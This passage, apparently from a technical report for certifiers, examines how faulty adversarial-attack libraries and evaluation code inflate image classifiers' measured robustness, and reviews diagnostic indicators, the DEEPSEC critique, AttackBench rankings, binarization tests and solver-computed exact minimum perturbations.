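The last fault in step 3 is unreachable misclassification. The attack gets stuck in a flat region or a poor local minimum that contains no adversarial example, so extra iterations don't help. To detect this, the tester removes the limit ε and runs the attack again. The attack could then turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so a successful change certainly exists. If the attack still fails, the cause is the attack and not the model's robustness. Pintor and colleagues call this indicator "unconstrained attack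 failure". The remedy is a different loss, which again takes a specialist to design.

### A success that the library throws away

Step 4 should return the best image on the path. Pintor and colleagues found that many implementations return the last one instead.

Suppose PGD runs for 40 steps on an image of a cat. The model's logit for "cat" starts 3.1 above the highest logit for any other class. At step 12, it is 0.2 below the logit for "dog", so the attack has succeeded. But PGD runs for a fixed number of steps, and the later ones overshoot, so by step 40 "cat" leads again by 0.4. The library returns the step-40 image, the model labels it "cat", and the report counts the image as robust. The step-12 image was within ε, and anyone could have confirmed the misclassification by running the model on it, but the library overwrote it at step 13.

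The "silent success" indicator triggers when the final image isn't adversarial but an earlier one on the attack's path was. Silent successes on 140 of the 1,000 images would account for the gap in the earlier example, where two laboratories measured 62% and 48% for the same model.

Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of four public libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. They note that many published defences were tested with these libraries or their predecessors, and recommend re-evaluating those defences once the code is corrected. AutoAttack has a related fault. It returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example. This is harmless when a tester runs AutoAttack directly on the model under test. But when a tester attacks a surrogate and passes the results to the real target, the target receives some unchanged images and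 classifies them as well as before.

At least one of the four libraries, Torchattacks, still has the fault. The PGD code on its documentation site keeps only the current image and returns it after the last step. Foolbox has had one release since the version that Pintor and colleagues examined. Safety CLI's notes for that release list a wrapper for EoT and a new attack, but no change to what PGD returns. ART has gone from version 1.11.0 to 1.20.1, so the old finding may not apply to the copy that a certifier installs today. Users of ART and CleverHans should check their own copies.

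A tester can check whether the library discards successes by running PGD at every length from 1 to 40 steps. If the model is deterministic and the starting point is fixed, a 12-step run ends at the image that a 40-step run passes through at step 12. If more images fool the model in at least one of these runs than in the 40-step run alone, the library is discarding successes. Newer software can save the tester this work. SecML-Torch's *PGD Attack with TensorBoard Tracking* shows how to record the loss, the prediction, the size of the change and the size of the gradient at every step, which is enough to detect silent successes and unfinished runs.

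Pintor and colleagues suggest fixing the fault with a wrapper that remembers the best image during the run. By default, the library rai_toolbox reports the best change over all steps, judged by the loss. But with cross-entropy, the highest loss doesn't always belong to a wrong answer. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 40% and three other classes 20% each, its answer is right and the loss is 0.92. If it gives the correct class 45% and one wrong class 55%, its answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. A wrapper for a certification test should first keep any image that the model misclassifies, and use the loss only to choose between such images.

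*AttackBench* (2024) reports many other coding errors across attack libraries, so these four are not an isolated case. A developer's own test code can be worse. The defence Sabre was published with claims that it was three times as robust as the state of the art and cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traced this result to a bug in the evaluation code that disrupted the gradients. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to zero. Sabre's developers responded by adding a new component, which contained a second bug. Changing one more line brought robust accuracy below that of the baseline.

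### The DEEPSEC platform

By 2019, faulty attacks in a shared toolkit had distorted published conclusions. The toolkit, DEEPSEC, was presented at a major security conference. It reimplemented many attacks and defences behind a common interface and compared them. Carlini examined four of its attacks and one of its defences in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (2019), and found at least one significant flaw in each.

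DEEPSEC reported that the fast gradient sign method succeeded 30.4% of the time on a handwritten-digit model with ε = 0.3. Carlini's version of the attack succeeded 66% of the time on the same model. Another attack, JSMA, succeeded 76% of the time with DEEPSEC's code and 95% with the official code in CleverHans. DEEPSEC's PGD succeeded 82.4% of the time, compared with 100% in earlier published work, but this comparison is weaker because Carlini didn't rerun the attack.

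DEEPSEC's version of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training also had problems. It used a smaller network, mixed in unaltered images and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. DEEPSEC then ranked this version below an older and weaker form of adversarial training.

Even with correct code, the comparison would have been flawed, because DEEPSEC used a non-adaptive method throughout the platform: it created its adversarial examples on an undefended model and replayed them against each defence. In a complaint posted with the project's code, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), Carlini compared this approach to designing a computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. Existing malware would stop working on it, but the computer would be no more secure.

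DEEPSEC also averaged the results over all the attacks and over different threat models. As Carlini explains, a score of 60% then means that an attacker who picks both a threat model and an attack at random, as no real attacker would, fails 60% of the time.

Several of these problems were visible in the published numbers, without any need to read the code:

- An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.6 succeeded less often than one limited to 0.2, although every change allowed to the second attacker was also allowed to the first.
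- One attack appeared stronger than another at 39% to 16.3%, but the first figure came from 134 images and the second from 1,000.
- The paper gave no measure of variation. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's fast gradient sign attack 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, enough to swamp many of the reported differences.

One of DEEPSEC's developers replied to the complaint about replayed attacks. The developer said the paper had stated at the start of its second section that it assumes an attacker who knows the model but doesn't know about the defence. The developer also argued that an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill, that nobody can prove a particular one is the best, and that users could run the attacks directly on most of the defended models by loading them into the platform. Carlini answered that this assumption about the attacker belonged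 in the abstract and beside every general conclusion. A speaker at another conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work against white-box attackers.

The developer was right that no one can prove an adaptive attack is the best, and a test of replayed attacks is legitimate if it is labelled as one. But the reply gives no reason to believe that the defences work against someone who knows about them, and it doesn't address the coding errors, which Carlini raised separately. The misquotation is a warning to certifiers, because readers of a certificate are even less likely than readers of a paper to look up its assumptions. Any restriction on the simulated attacker should appear next to the score.

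### Seven defences tested again

Pintor and colleagues put their indicators in a fixed order. The tester first checks a small sample of images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, since either fault would make a full run useless. After fixing any problem, the tester runs the attack on all the images, checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, and repeats the attack on affected images. If the attack still fails and no indicator has triggered, the tester tries the unconstrained attack on a small sample.

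The tests used samples of ten images and reported a fault if it appeared in even one. Ten is a small sample for a certificate. If a fault affects one image in ten, a random sample of ten will miss it 35% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for a sample of 50.

They applied the procedure to seven published defences, using 100 test images for each. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The two APGD columns show results for AutoAttack's step-adjusting attack, one with the cross-entropy (CE) loss and one with the DLR loss.

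| Defence | Faults in the original test | Original test | APGD, CE | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Shattered gradients, unreachable misclassification | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | Stochastic gradients, silent success, non-convergence, unreachable misclassification | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | Stochastic gradients, silent success, non-convergence | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
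| Ensemble diversity | Non-convergence, unreachable misclassification | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Non-convergence, unreachable misclassification | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | Shattered gradients, non-adaptive attack | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | Non-convergence, unreachable misclassification | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Some of the attacks needed only a small fix. Ensemble diversity combines several networks trained to differ, and its robust accuracy fell from 48% to zero when the number of PGD steps rose from 10 to 100. Defensive distillation trains a network so that its final layer saturates, which wipes out the gradient. Taking the gradient from the logits instead reduced robust accuracy from 95% to 1%. The original tests of two other defences had used a version of PGD without the sign function, so tiny gradients produced tiny steps.

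The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes the loss very uneven. In its original test, 23% of the images had silent successes, where the attack found an image that fooled the model but returned one that didn't. Returning the best image found, with no other change, would have lowered the measured robust accuracy from 67% to 44%.

APGD would have exposed most of these defences without any diagnosis. The better of its two versions came within two points of the repaired attack on four of the seven. On the other three, it left accuracy at 28%, 12% and 51%, while the repaired attacks reduced it to 9%, 0% and 1%. Those three have noisy gradients, random transformations or a component without a gradient. The complete AutoAttack suite might have done better, because it also includes FAB and Square Attack. Repeated runs of Square Attack reduced the accuracy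 of the Xiao model discussed earlier, a k-winners-take-all network, to 7.40%.

The version of APGD that worked also varied between defences. The cross-entropy version failed completely on defensive distillation, and the DLR version failed on Turning a Weakness into a Strength, which adds detectors for adversarial inputs.

Pintor and colleagues chose these defences because most had already been broken, so the table shows that the indicators can diagnose known failures but gives little idea of how often they would catch an unknown one. The exception is deep neural rejection, which adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. Nobody had reported a problem with it before, and four of the people who proposed it also helped break it.

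To look for false alarms, they also ran a sound PGD attack on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. Robust accuracy was zero for the first and 48% for the second, and no indicator triggered. None triggered on an Android malware detector or a speech-command classifier either. On a Windows malware detector, however, they found shattered gradients and unreachable misclassification, as well as silent successes on 12% of the files. The detector had appeared to withstand the attack on 26% of the malicious files, so keeping the best version the attack found of each file would have lowered this to 14%.

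### Six more models, and what a clean result means

Pintor and colleagues then ran both versions of APGD on six more models claimed to be robust, five of them from RobustBench. Robust accuracy on those five ranged from 47% to 65%. Only the unconstrained attack failure indicator triggered, on two to five of the ten sampled images. The sixth model, from Stutz and colleagues, kept 90% accuracy, and all ten unconstrained attacks on it failed.

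Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, but they give no results from repaired attacks on these models, so we can't tell from their work how far the scores would fall. For the Stutz model, the 90% is close to worthless as evidence, because the attack couldn't fool the model even when it could change the image completely. The case against the other five is weaker, because the indicator shows that APGD sometimes gets stuck on them, but not that it missed adversarial examples within ε. As noted earlier, adding a strong attack to AutoAttack lowered the scores of three top RobustBench models by at most 0.06 points. A certifier who sees this indicator trigger should commission an attack with a different loss before accepting or rejecting the score.

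A model may still be vulnerable even if none of the checks for known faults triggers. Pintor and colleagues warn that a different, more powerful attack might still lower robust accuracy further, and they compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. Their list of known faults was incomplete until recently. Four widely used libraries were discarding successful attacks before anyone had described this fault, and a check limited to the faults known at the time would have missed it.

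## Ranking attack implementations against each other

Pintor and colleagues' indicators help a tester find faults in a single run. A tester can also judge an implementation by running it on a model already tested with many other attacks and measuring how far it falls short of the best result. *AttackBench* does this for 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six public libraries (ART, Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and AdvLib) and from the attack inventors' original code.

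### From model to score

The benchmark has five stages. The first assembles a "zoo" of nine target models. Five classify CIFAR-10 images: an undefended network, one with a provable defence, two adversarially trained networks, and a k-winners-take-all network, whose gradients mislead many attacks. The other four models classify ImageNet photographs, and three of these models are adversarially trained.

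In the second stage, every attack queries the model through a wrapper that counts forward and backward passes for each image. The limit is 2,000 passes, or 1,000 steps for an attack that needs one of each per step. Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero. The attack keeps running without an error but makes no further progress, so the developers don't need to alter its code.

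The wrapper also saves the smallest successful change found during an attack, even if the library later overwrites it. This corrects for libraries that return the last image instead of the best one, but it also lets a library score better in the benchmark than it performs for an ordinary user. Torchattacks' PGD, which has this fault, scores 97.8% on one of the adversarially trained models. The result files record the distance from the original for both the returned image and the best one. For a certifier who plans to use the library without the wrapper, the returned image's distance is the relevant one.

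Some attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error, while PGD and APGD need a fixed ε. To compare them, the benchmark runs the fixed-ε attacks at ten values of ε. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value where the attack fails and one where it succeeds, and then keeps trying the midpoint between them. Each of the ten runs gets about 100 steps.

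The third stage turns the distances into a security evaluation curve, which shows robust accuracy at every ε. A stronger attack pushes accuracy down sooner and leaves a smaller area under the curve. For a reference, the benchmark takes the smallest change that any attack found for each image and draws the curve of this combined attack. The local optimality ξ of an attack on one model is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

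Here ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the smallest ε at which the combined attack breaks every image. A is the area under the tested attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the combined attack's curve. ρε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds.

Suppose ρ is 0.90, ε₀ is 1, the combined attack leaves an area of 0.30 and the tested attack leaves 0.45. Then ξ is (0.90 − 0.45)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 0.75, so the tested attack achieved three quarters of the combined attack's reduction in area. An attack that doesn't reduce the area scores 0, and one that matches the best known result on every image scores 1.

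The fourth stage computes an attack's global optimality by averaging its local scores over all the models for a dataset. The fifth ranks the attacks by global optimality, separately for each norm.

### The main results

The benchmark used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 from ImageNet. It ran every attack in its untargeted form, mostly with default settings. On CIFAR-10, it tested 6 implementations under ℓ0 (the number of changed values), 21 under ℓ1 (the sum of the sizes of the changes), 42 under ℓ2 (straight-line distance), and 33 under ℓ∞. The developers dropped many of the weaker implementations before the ImageNet tests, which covered 35.

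The table gives the top attack for each norm, with its global optimality in per cent.

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Score | Best on ImageNet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, original code | 98.4 | σ-zero, original code | 99.8 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, AdvLib | 93.2 | APGD, original code | 98.0 |
| ℓ2 | DDN, AdvLib and Foolbox | 92.9 | DDN, AdvLib and Foolbox | 98.6 |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, original code | 97.6 | Targeted APGD, AdvLib | 99.2 |

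None of the winners uses a fixed step size, and nearly all the high-ranking attacks rescale the gradient so that its magnitude doesn't determine the step length. No attack reached 100%, which supports combining several.

The highest-scoring attack isn't always worth the extra computing time. On ImageNet under ℓ1, APGD scored 0.7 points better than PDPGD but took three times as long. Ranking attacks by speed can also be misleading. VFGA was the fastest ℓ0 attack in its group, but its success rate fell from 94.4% on CIFAR-10 to 63.6% on ImageNet, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

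*AttackBench* reports that the best implementations tend to come from AdvLib, Foolbox or the original code, and seldom from ART, CleverHans or DeepRobust. But the results for individual models don't support choosing an implementation by its library alone. The next table averages these results for PGD, the most familiar attack, over the five CIFAR-10 models.

| Library | PGD under ℓ∞ | PGD under ℓ2 |
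|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 93.2 | 54.7 |
| Foolbox | 91.2 | 79.7 |
| Torchattacks | 89.4 | 83.0 |
| DeepRobust | 89.1 | 58.7 |
| ART | 88.2 | 82.4 |

Under ℓ∞, the five libraries are within 5 points of one another, and ART's PGD is a reasonable choice. Under ℓ2, AdvLib drops from first place to last. ART's version of BIM, a close relative of PGD, scored only 22.6% under ℓ2, while Foolbox's averaged 88.3%. A certifier therefore has to validate the particular attack under the particular norm rather than rely on the library's reputation.

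### Five restarts on a fixed budget

The gap mentioned earlier, between 26% for ART and 90.9% for another version of the same attack, is for APGD under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10. The 2025 follow-up attributes the higher score to AdvLib, but in the original results that score is for the inventors' code, and AdvLib's version averages about 81%.

The benchmark's developers traced the gap to the number of random restarts, which is five by default in ART and one in the other two versions. More restarts normally make an attack stronger, but here they use up the fixed number of passes.

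Suppose the smallest change that fools the model on an image has size 4.1. The search starts at ε = 10 and succeeds, succeeds again at 5, and fails at 2.5. With one restart, each try needs at most 200 passes, so the search can make all ten tries and ends very close to 4.1. With five restarts, the two successes may still use only 200 passes each, but the failure at 2.5 uses 1,000. The next try, at 3.75, runs out of passes, so the attack's best result remains 5.

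If this explanation is right, ART's code isn't faulty. A laboratory that tests at a single ε and lets the attack finish runs no search that could be cut short, and ART's five restarts would probably help it. The 26% measures how ART's default performs under the benchmark's budget, not the share of vulnerabilities ART would find in a certification test.

The explanation may also be incomplete. ART's version used an average of 1,176 passes per image under ℓ1, so the budget can't have run out on every image. Under ℓ2, ART's APGD almost matched the original on the undefended network (95.8% against 97.9%) but fell far behind on an adversarially trained one (54.3% against 96.0%). Running ART's version with one restart would show how much of the gap the restarts cause, but *AttackBench* doesn't report such a run.

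ART's APGD also found an adversarial example for 98.8% of the images under ℓ1 when the size of the change was unlimited, so checking only that the attack eventually succeeds would not have revealed the problem.

### When the original code does worse

Library versions of an attack can outperform the inventors' code, so that code isn't always a reliable standard for checking them. Carlini used the official implementation of JSMA as the standard when he checked DEEPSEC's version. For APGD on ImageNet, however, the original implementation scored only 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97%.

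The benchmark's developers point to the default loss, which is cross-entropy in the original code and DLR in AdvLib. The full AutoAttack suite of Croce and Hein guards against the weakness of cross-entropy with its targeted DLR run, but someone who runs the suite's APGD alone with its defaults loses that protection.

Here too the evidence is mixed. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the original code scored 97.5%, slightly above AdvLib's average of about 96%. It would be odd for the choice of loss to lower the score by 58 points on one dataset and not at all on the other. The paper's results also contradict each other, since its table of the best attacks shows the original APGD performing about as well as AdvLib's on ImageNet under ℓ2. Until somebody reruns the original code with the DLR loss, the default loss is only the most likely explanation.

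Original code may also fail on other people's models, because researchers write it to run their own experiments. The original code for BB, an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary between classes, crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified after the first step. Three of the four people behind *Foolbox native* also helped invent BB, yet Foolbox's version is among the lowest-ranked attacks under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2, Foolbox's version made no backward passes.

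A certifier mainly needs an attack that finds adversarial examples. If a library's version departs from the paper but finds adversarial examples with smaller changes to the input, it is the better tool for the test. The original implementation is still the best evidence of what the attack's inventors meant, and a certifier that claims to have run a published attack should be able to explain any departure from it.

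### Bugs, defaults and budgets

A low score can have several causes, and they call for different remedies. The clearest bugs make the program stop. Besides the one in BB, the benchmark's developers found two such crashes:

- DeepFool in Torchattacks fails during batch processing if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- FMN in Foolbox fails under ℓ0 when it projects the image back into the permitted range.

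A bug that lets an attack run finish is more dangerous than a crash, which seldom produces a misleading certificate because the tester can see that the run failed. With images in batches of 128, Torchattacks' APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on each of the five CIFAR-10 models, so it never began its search. When the developers supplied one image at a time, it performed about as well as the original implementation, which scored 98.5%. A tester who logged the number of passes would have spotted the failed runs at once.

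According to its source code, Torchattacks runs APGD by default for 10 steps, with one restart and the cross-entropy loss. Users can change these settings, and the best values depend on the test. The benchmark runs APGD for about 100 steps at each ε, so its score for Torchattacks doesn't measure how well a 10-step run performs.

Other differences come from the limit of 2,000 passes. Some versions of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough. With a higher limit, these versions might find the same adversarial examples as a more efficient one. Carlini and Wagner's attack often runs for 10,000 steps by default, and the developers shortened it to fit the limit, which may partly explain its low rank.

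A certifier can separate these causes by testing for them in turn. The first step is to set the loss, the number of steps and the number of restarts to the same values in both implementations. If the gap closes, a different default setting caused it. If it remains, the certifier raises the limit on passes until neither attack improves any further. A gap that survives both changes probably comes from a bug or an undocumented difference in the algorithm, and the certifier can start looking for it in the images on which only one attack succeeds. SecML-Torch makes part of this easier because it can run attacks from Foolbox and AdvLib through one interface.

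### How far to trust the ranking

The reference curve shows the best result that any attack in the pool achieved, which may be well short of the true worst case. If all the attacks miss the same adversarial examples, the best of them can still score close to 100%. Only a test with a known answer can reveal these shared failures.

The scores also change with the pool of attacks. In the earlier example, suppose a new attack lowers the best area from 0.30 to 0.20 while ε₀ stays the same. The tested attack's score falls from 0.75 to 0.45/0.70, or 0.64, although its code and results have not changed. A validation report that cites an optimality score should therefore give the score's date and the list of attacks used to compute it.

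A certificate usually concerns one ε, but the score covers the whole curve. Suppose attack A leaves accuracy at 90% up to ε = 0.25 and cuts it to 30% beyond that. Attack B cuts it to 60% up to ε = 0.5 and to 30% beyond that. The area under both curves is 0.45, so both attacks score 0.75. But at ε = 0.2, robust accuracy is 90% under A and 60% under B. A certifier should compare the curves at the ε in its own threat model.

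Averaging over models can hide an attack's failure on one of them. Under ℓ∞, the original FAB scored at least 95% on four of the five CIFAR-10 models but 0.8% on the k-winners-take-all network, for an average of 78%. That average would be a poor guide for a certifier testing a defence with misleading gradients. The local score on the model most similar to the defence is more useful, and the lowest local score is a better warning of possible failure than the average.

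Some published scores don't match the formula, which should give 0 to an attack that does nothing. The failed runs of Torchattacks' APGD under ℓ∞ received between 56% and 66%. On the undefended network, its success rate was 5.2%, presumably the images that the network already misclassified. Whatever the cause of the mismatch, low scores are unreliable unless the attack succeeded on nearly every image with no limit on the size of the change. DeepRobust's 58.7% for PGD under ℓ2 doesn't meet this condition, because the attack succeeded on only about 37% of the images. The top attacks mostly meet it, as does ART's APGD under ℓ1.

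The benchmark isn't fully independent either. Its developers include people who invented σ-zero and DDN, the winners under ℓ0 and ℓ2. AdvLib's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* links to the code repository of Jérôme Rony, one of the benchmark's two lead developers, for installation. The limit of 1,000 steps also follows several of the developers' earlier papers. These ties don't make the results wrong, and APGD and PDPGD, which come from other groups, also did very well. Anyone can recompute the scores from the recorded distances, but a certifier relying on the ranking should have someone outside the benchmark's team repeat the part that matters to it.

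The evidence comes from only nine image classifiers, and the defended ones date from 2019 to 2023. The benchmark also leaves out attacks that don't use gradients, such as Square Attack. The developers believe the method would carry over to malware detectors, but they haven't yet tested it there.

### The warning to certifiers

In their 2025 follow-up, Cinà and colleagues apply these findings to certification. They warn against "naive reliance on off-the-shelf attack implementations", especially in safety-critical or regulatory work, and argue that flawed tools may invalidate any certification based on them. The follow-up adds little new evidence because it mostly summarises the earlier experiments. Its warning is sound for systems that pass an attack test, but a verified failure is still valid even if the tool that found it is poor.

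On the project's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor suggest that incorrect evaluations may have inflated published results, perhaps enough that the whole field needs to be re-evaluated. The benchmark shows that this could have happened, but not how often, because it didn't rerun the evaluations in published papers.

The website advertises an up-to-date ranking but still describes the original 102 implementations. It is safest to treat the published scores as measurements of the library versions available in 2024. A certifier using a newer release of ART can't assume that it has the same faults or strengths as the benchmarked version.

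*AttackBenchLib* (Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues) repackages the benchmark as a library that testers can run on other models, which would let a certifier compare implementations on something close to the system under test. Version 1.0.9 adds the SuperDeepFool attack and support for a seventh library, Advertorch. Its list of attacks omits σ-zero, the attack that the benchmark ranked best under ℓ0, and it marks two of its wrappers as not yet functional.

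AdvLib must be installed manually, and DeepRobust works only with Python 3.9 and an old version of another package. A laboratory comparing all the libraries may therefore need separate environments, and it should record the software versions in each.

### Rankings for black-box attacks

Certifiers often test products whose internals they can't see, and *AttackBench* offers them little help. The closest equivalent for such products is *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which compares 29 attacks that query the target model with 30 that build adversarial examples on a surrogate and transfer them to the target. It reports 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet.

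The best attack depended on the attacker's access. CISA was the best of the attacks that use only the predicted label, and MCG was the best of those that also use the model's confidence scores. Among attacks that transfer examples from another model, SIA was best at causing any wrong answer and Bayesian Attack at causing a chosen one. A certifier can use these results to check whether a toolkit's black-box attacks are out of date for the access assumed in the threat model.

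Rankings of attack algorithms don't show whether the toolkit's code is correct. Zheng and colleagues wrote their own versions of all 59 attacks in a single codebase. This makes the comparison between algorithms fairer, but it leaves the versions in ART, Foolbox and other public libraries untested. A certifier could still use their code as a second implementation, running it and the toolkit's version of the same attack on one public model with the same ε and number of queries, and investigating any large difference before testing the product.

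## Tests with a known answer and provable bounds

A tester needs a case with a known answer to measure the adversarial examples that every attack in *AttackBench* misses. The tester can raise the perturbation budget until every input must have an adversarial example, plant a weakness in the model, or, for a small network, compute the worst case exactly.

### Removing the limit

The easiest control to run is the unconstrained attack that Pintor and colleagues use as their final check. With no limit on the size of the change, an attack should succeed on every input, unless the model gives every image the same label.

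If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic model can give that grey image only one label, so if the test set has ten equally common classes, robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 can't exceed 10%. A tool that reports 35% has missed adversarial examples for at least a quarter of the images.

An attack that fails this control is disqualified for the model in question, but a pass is only weak evidence that the attack works well. ART's APGD passed almost perfectly in *AttackBench* and still scored badly. A certifier needs to know whether the attack finds errors within ε, and testing that requires deliberately placing an error within that distance.

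### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, describe such a test, which they call the binarization test. Most classifiers consist of many layers that turn the image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer that turns the features into logits. The test keeps the earlier layers and replaces the final one. For each test image, the tester takes these steps:

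1. Draw random images around the original. Most of them, the inner points, lie inside the budget, and at least one, the boundary point, lies at a distance of exactly ε. Zimmermann and colleagues mostly used 999 inner points and one boundary point, in which every pixel had moved by the full ε.
2. Run all these images through the unchanged layers and record their features.
3. Train a new final layer with only two classes, one for the original and the inner points and the other for the boundary point. If the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly, skip the image.
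4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original model's, because very large or very small logits can defeat a weak attack by themselves.
5. Run the attack from the original evaluation on this two-class model and record whether it finds an image within ε that receives the second label.

The boundary point is an adversarial example by construction, so if the attack fails, the failure is due to a flaw in the attack. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95.

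A high score would mean little if random guessing did as well. The tester therefore also tries random images within the budget, roughly as many as the attack had queries, and records how often one of them works. The attack should succeed much more often than these random trials.

The tester can make the test harder by moving the dividing line between the two classes closer to the boundary point, which leaves a smaller region for the attack to find. Zimmermann and colleagues tried this with three attacks on one published defence. The defence had a robust accuracy of 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the test got harder, the scores of PGD and APGD fell while FAB's stayed at 1.0, a difference that an easy version of the test would not have shown.

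They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack gets a nearly perfect score, then comparing that score with the one from random guessing. This is reasonable for researchers checking their own work, but it lets a developer make the test easier until a weak attack passes. A certifier should fix the difficulty beforehand and report the score from random guessing next to the attack's.

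The test works for attacks that don't use gradients, unlike Pintor and colleagues' indicators. It requires enough access to replace the model's final layer, even if the attack is black-box. A classifier without a linear final layer needs its own version of the test.

### Thirteen published evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen peer-reviewed defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. The evaluations of eleven defences failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defences, but nobody had yet broken the other two.

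In the evaluation of one of the two, by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found the planted example for only 4% of the images, a score of 0.04. The evaluation code had left some of the model's internal statistics unfrozen, so the model changed during the attack. (ART's component for object detectors once had a similar bug.) Freezing the statistics and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 increased the score to 1.0. These changes also reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

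The other, by Yang and colleagues, adds a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack on such a system has to fool the classifier and escape the detector, so the test has two versions. In the regular version, the planted example escapes the detector. In the inverted version, the detector flags it, and the attack has to find an image that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 on the regular version and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that fools the classifier while imitating the features of an ordinary image. It scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

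Two flawed evaluations passed:

- In the evaluation of a defence by Sen and colleagues, the attack itself worked, but the code gave it the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. When the model had already misclassified an image, the attack pushed it away from the wrong answer and sometimes corrected it. The two-class model labels every original image correctly, so this mistake can't show up in the test.
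- For a defence by Zhang and Wang, random guessing found an adversarial example more than 75% of the time, even with 9,999 inner points. The test was too easy to expose a weak attack.

The first of these cases matters more to certifiers, because a validated toolkit can still give a wrong result if somebody passes it the wrong labels. A certifier therefore has to check both the toolkit and the script that calls it.

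Zimmermann and colleagues compare a robustness claim to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reviewer can reject a proof by finding an error in it, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, they argue, a failed test is enough to set a robustness claim aside, even if nobody has broken the defence. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which suits certification.

Every original evaluation in the experiment turned out to be flawed, so the experiment provides more evidence about missed faults than about false alarms. For four of the defences, even the improved attack that broke them scored below 0.95. Stronger attacks on these four may exist, or the test may have been harder than the defence itself. Either way, the score affects only how much weight a certifier should give to the inputs that an attack failed to break.

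### Exact minimum distances

A planted example shows whether an attack finds a weakness that somebody added, but not how close the attack comes to the worst case on the original model. For small networks, a solver can compute that worst case.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex. Given an image, a wrong label and a distance δ, Reluplex either finds an image within δ that the network gives that label or proves that none exists. By repeatedly narrowing the range of possible distances, they found the smallest successful change to within 0.001. They did this for ten images of handwritten digits and all nine wrong labels for each, or 90 searches per network and norm. The networks had only three layers of 24 neurons.

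Under the ℓ∞ norm, the true smallest adversarial change was on average about 12% smaller than the one Carlini and Wagner's attack found. Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network and 81 on an adversarially trained one, so the average leaves out the searches it did not finish.

Some individual gaps were much larger. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found, and for a digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the gap ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target label. The gradient had at first led the attack away from the nearest adversarial example and to a worse one. Starting with a small step in the right direction fixed this, but random steps hardly helped, so the random restarts that toolkits offer may not close such gaps. When the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly for the others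 too.

A 12% overestimate matters most for images whose true minimum lies just below ε. Suppose the smallest successful change to an image is 0.095 and the attack finds one of 0.106. If ε is 0.1, the image wrongly passes as robust. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) confirms this for PGD, which was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the smallest one lay close to ε.

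Attacks look better when tested on much larger samples. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) tested about 2,250 images each from a handwritten-digit dataset and CIFAR-10. For each image, they took the smallest change found by a pool of six attacks and random noise, and compared it with the exact minimum computed by MIPVerify, a solver from Tjeng and colleagues. The pool's distances exceeded the minimum by an average of 4.09% for digits and 2.21% for CIFAR-10. Leaving out the random noise and the fast gradient sign method made almost no difference, and they conclude that the choice of attacks matters more than the number.

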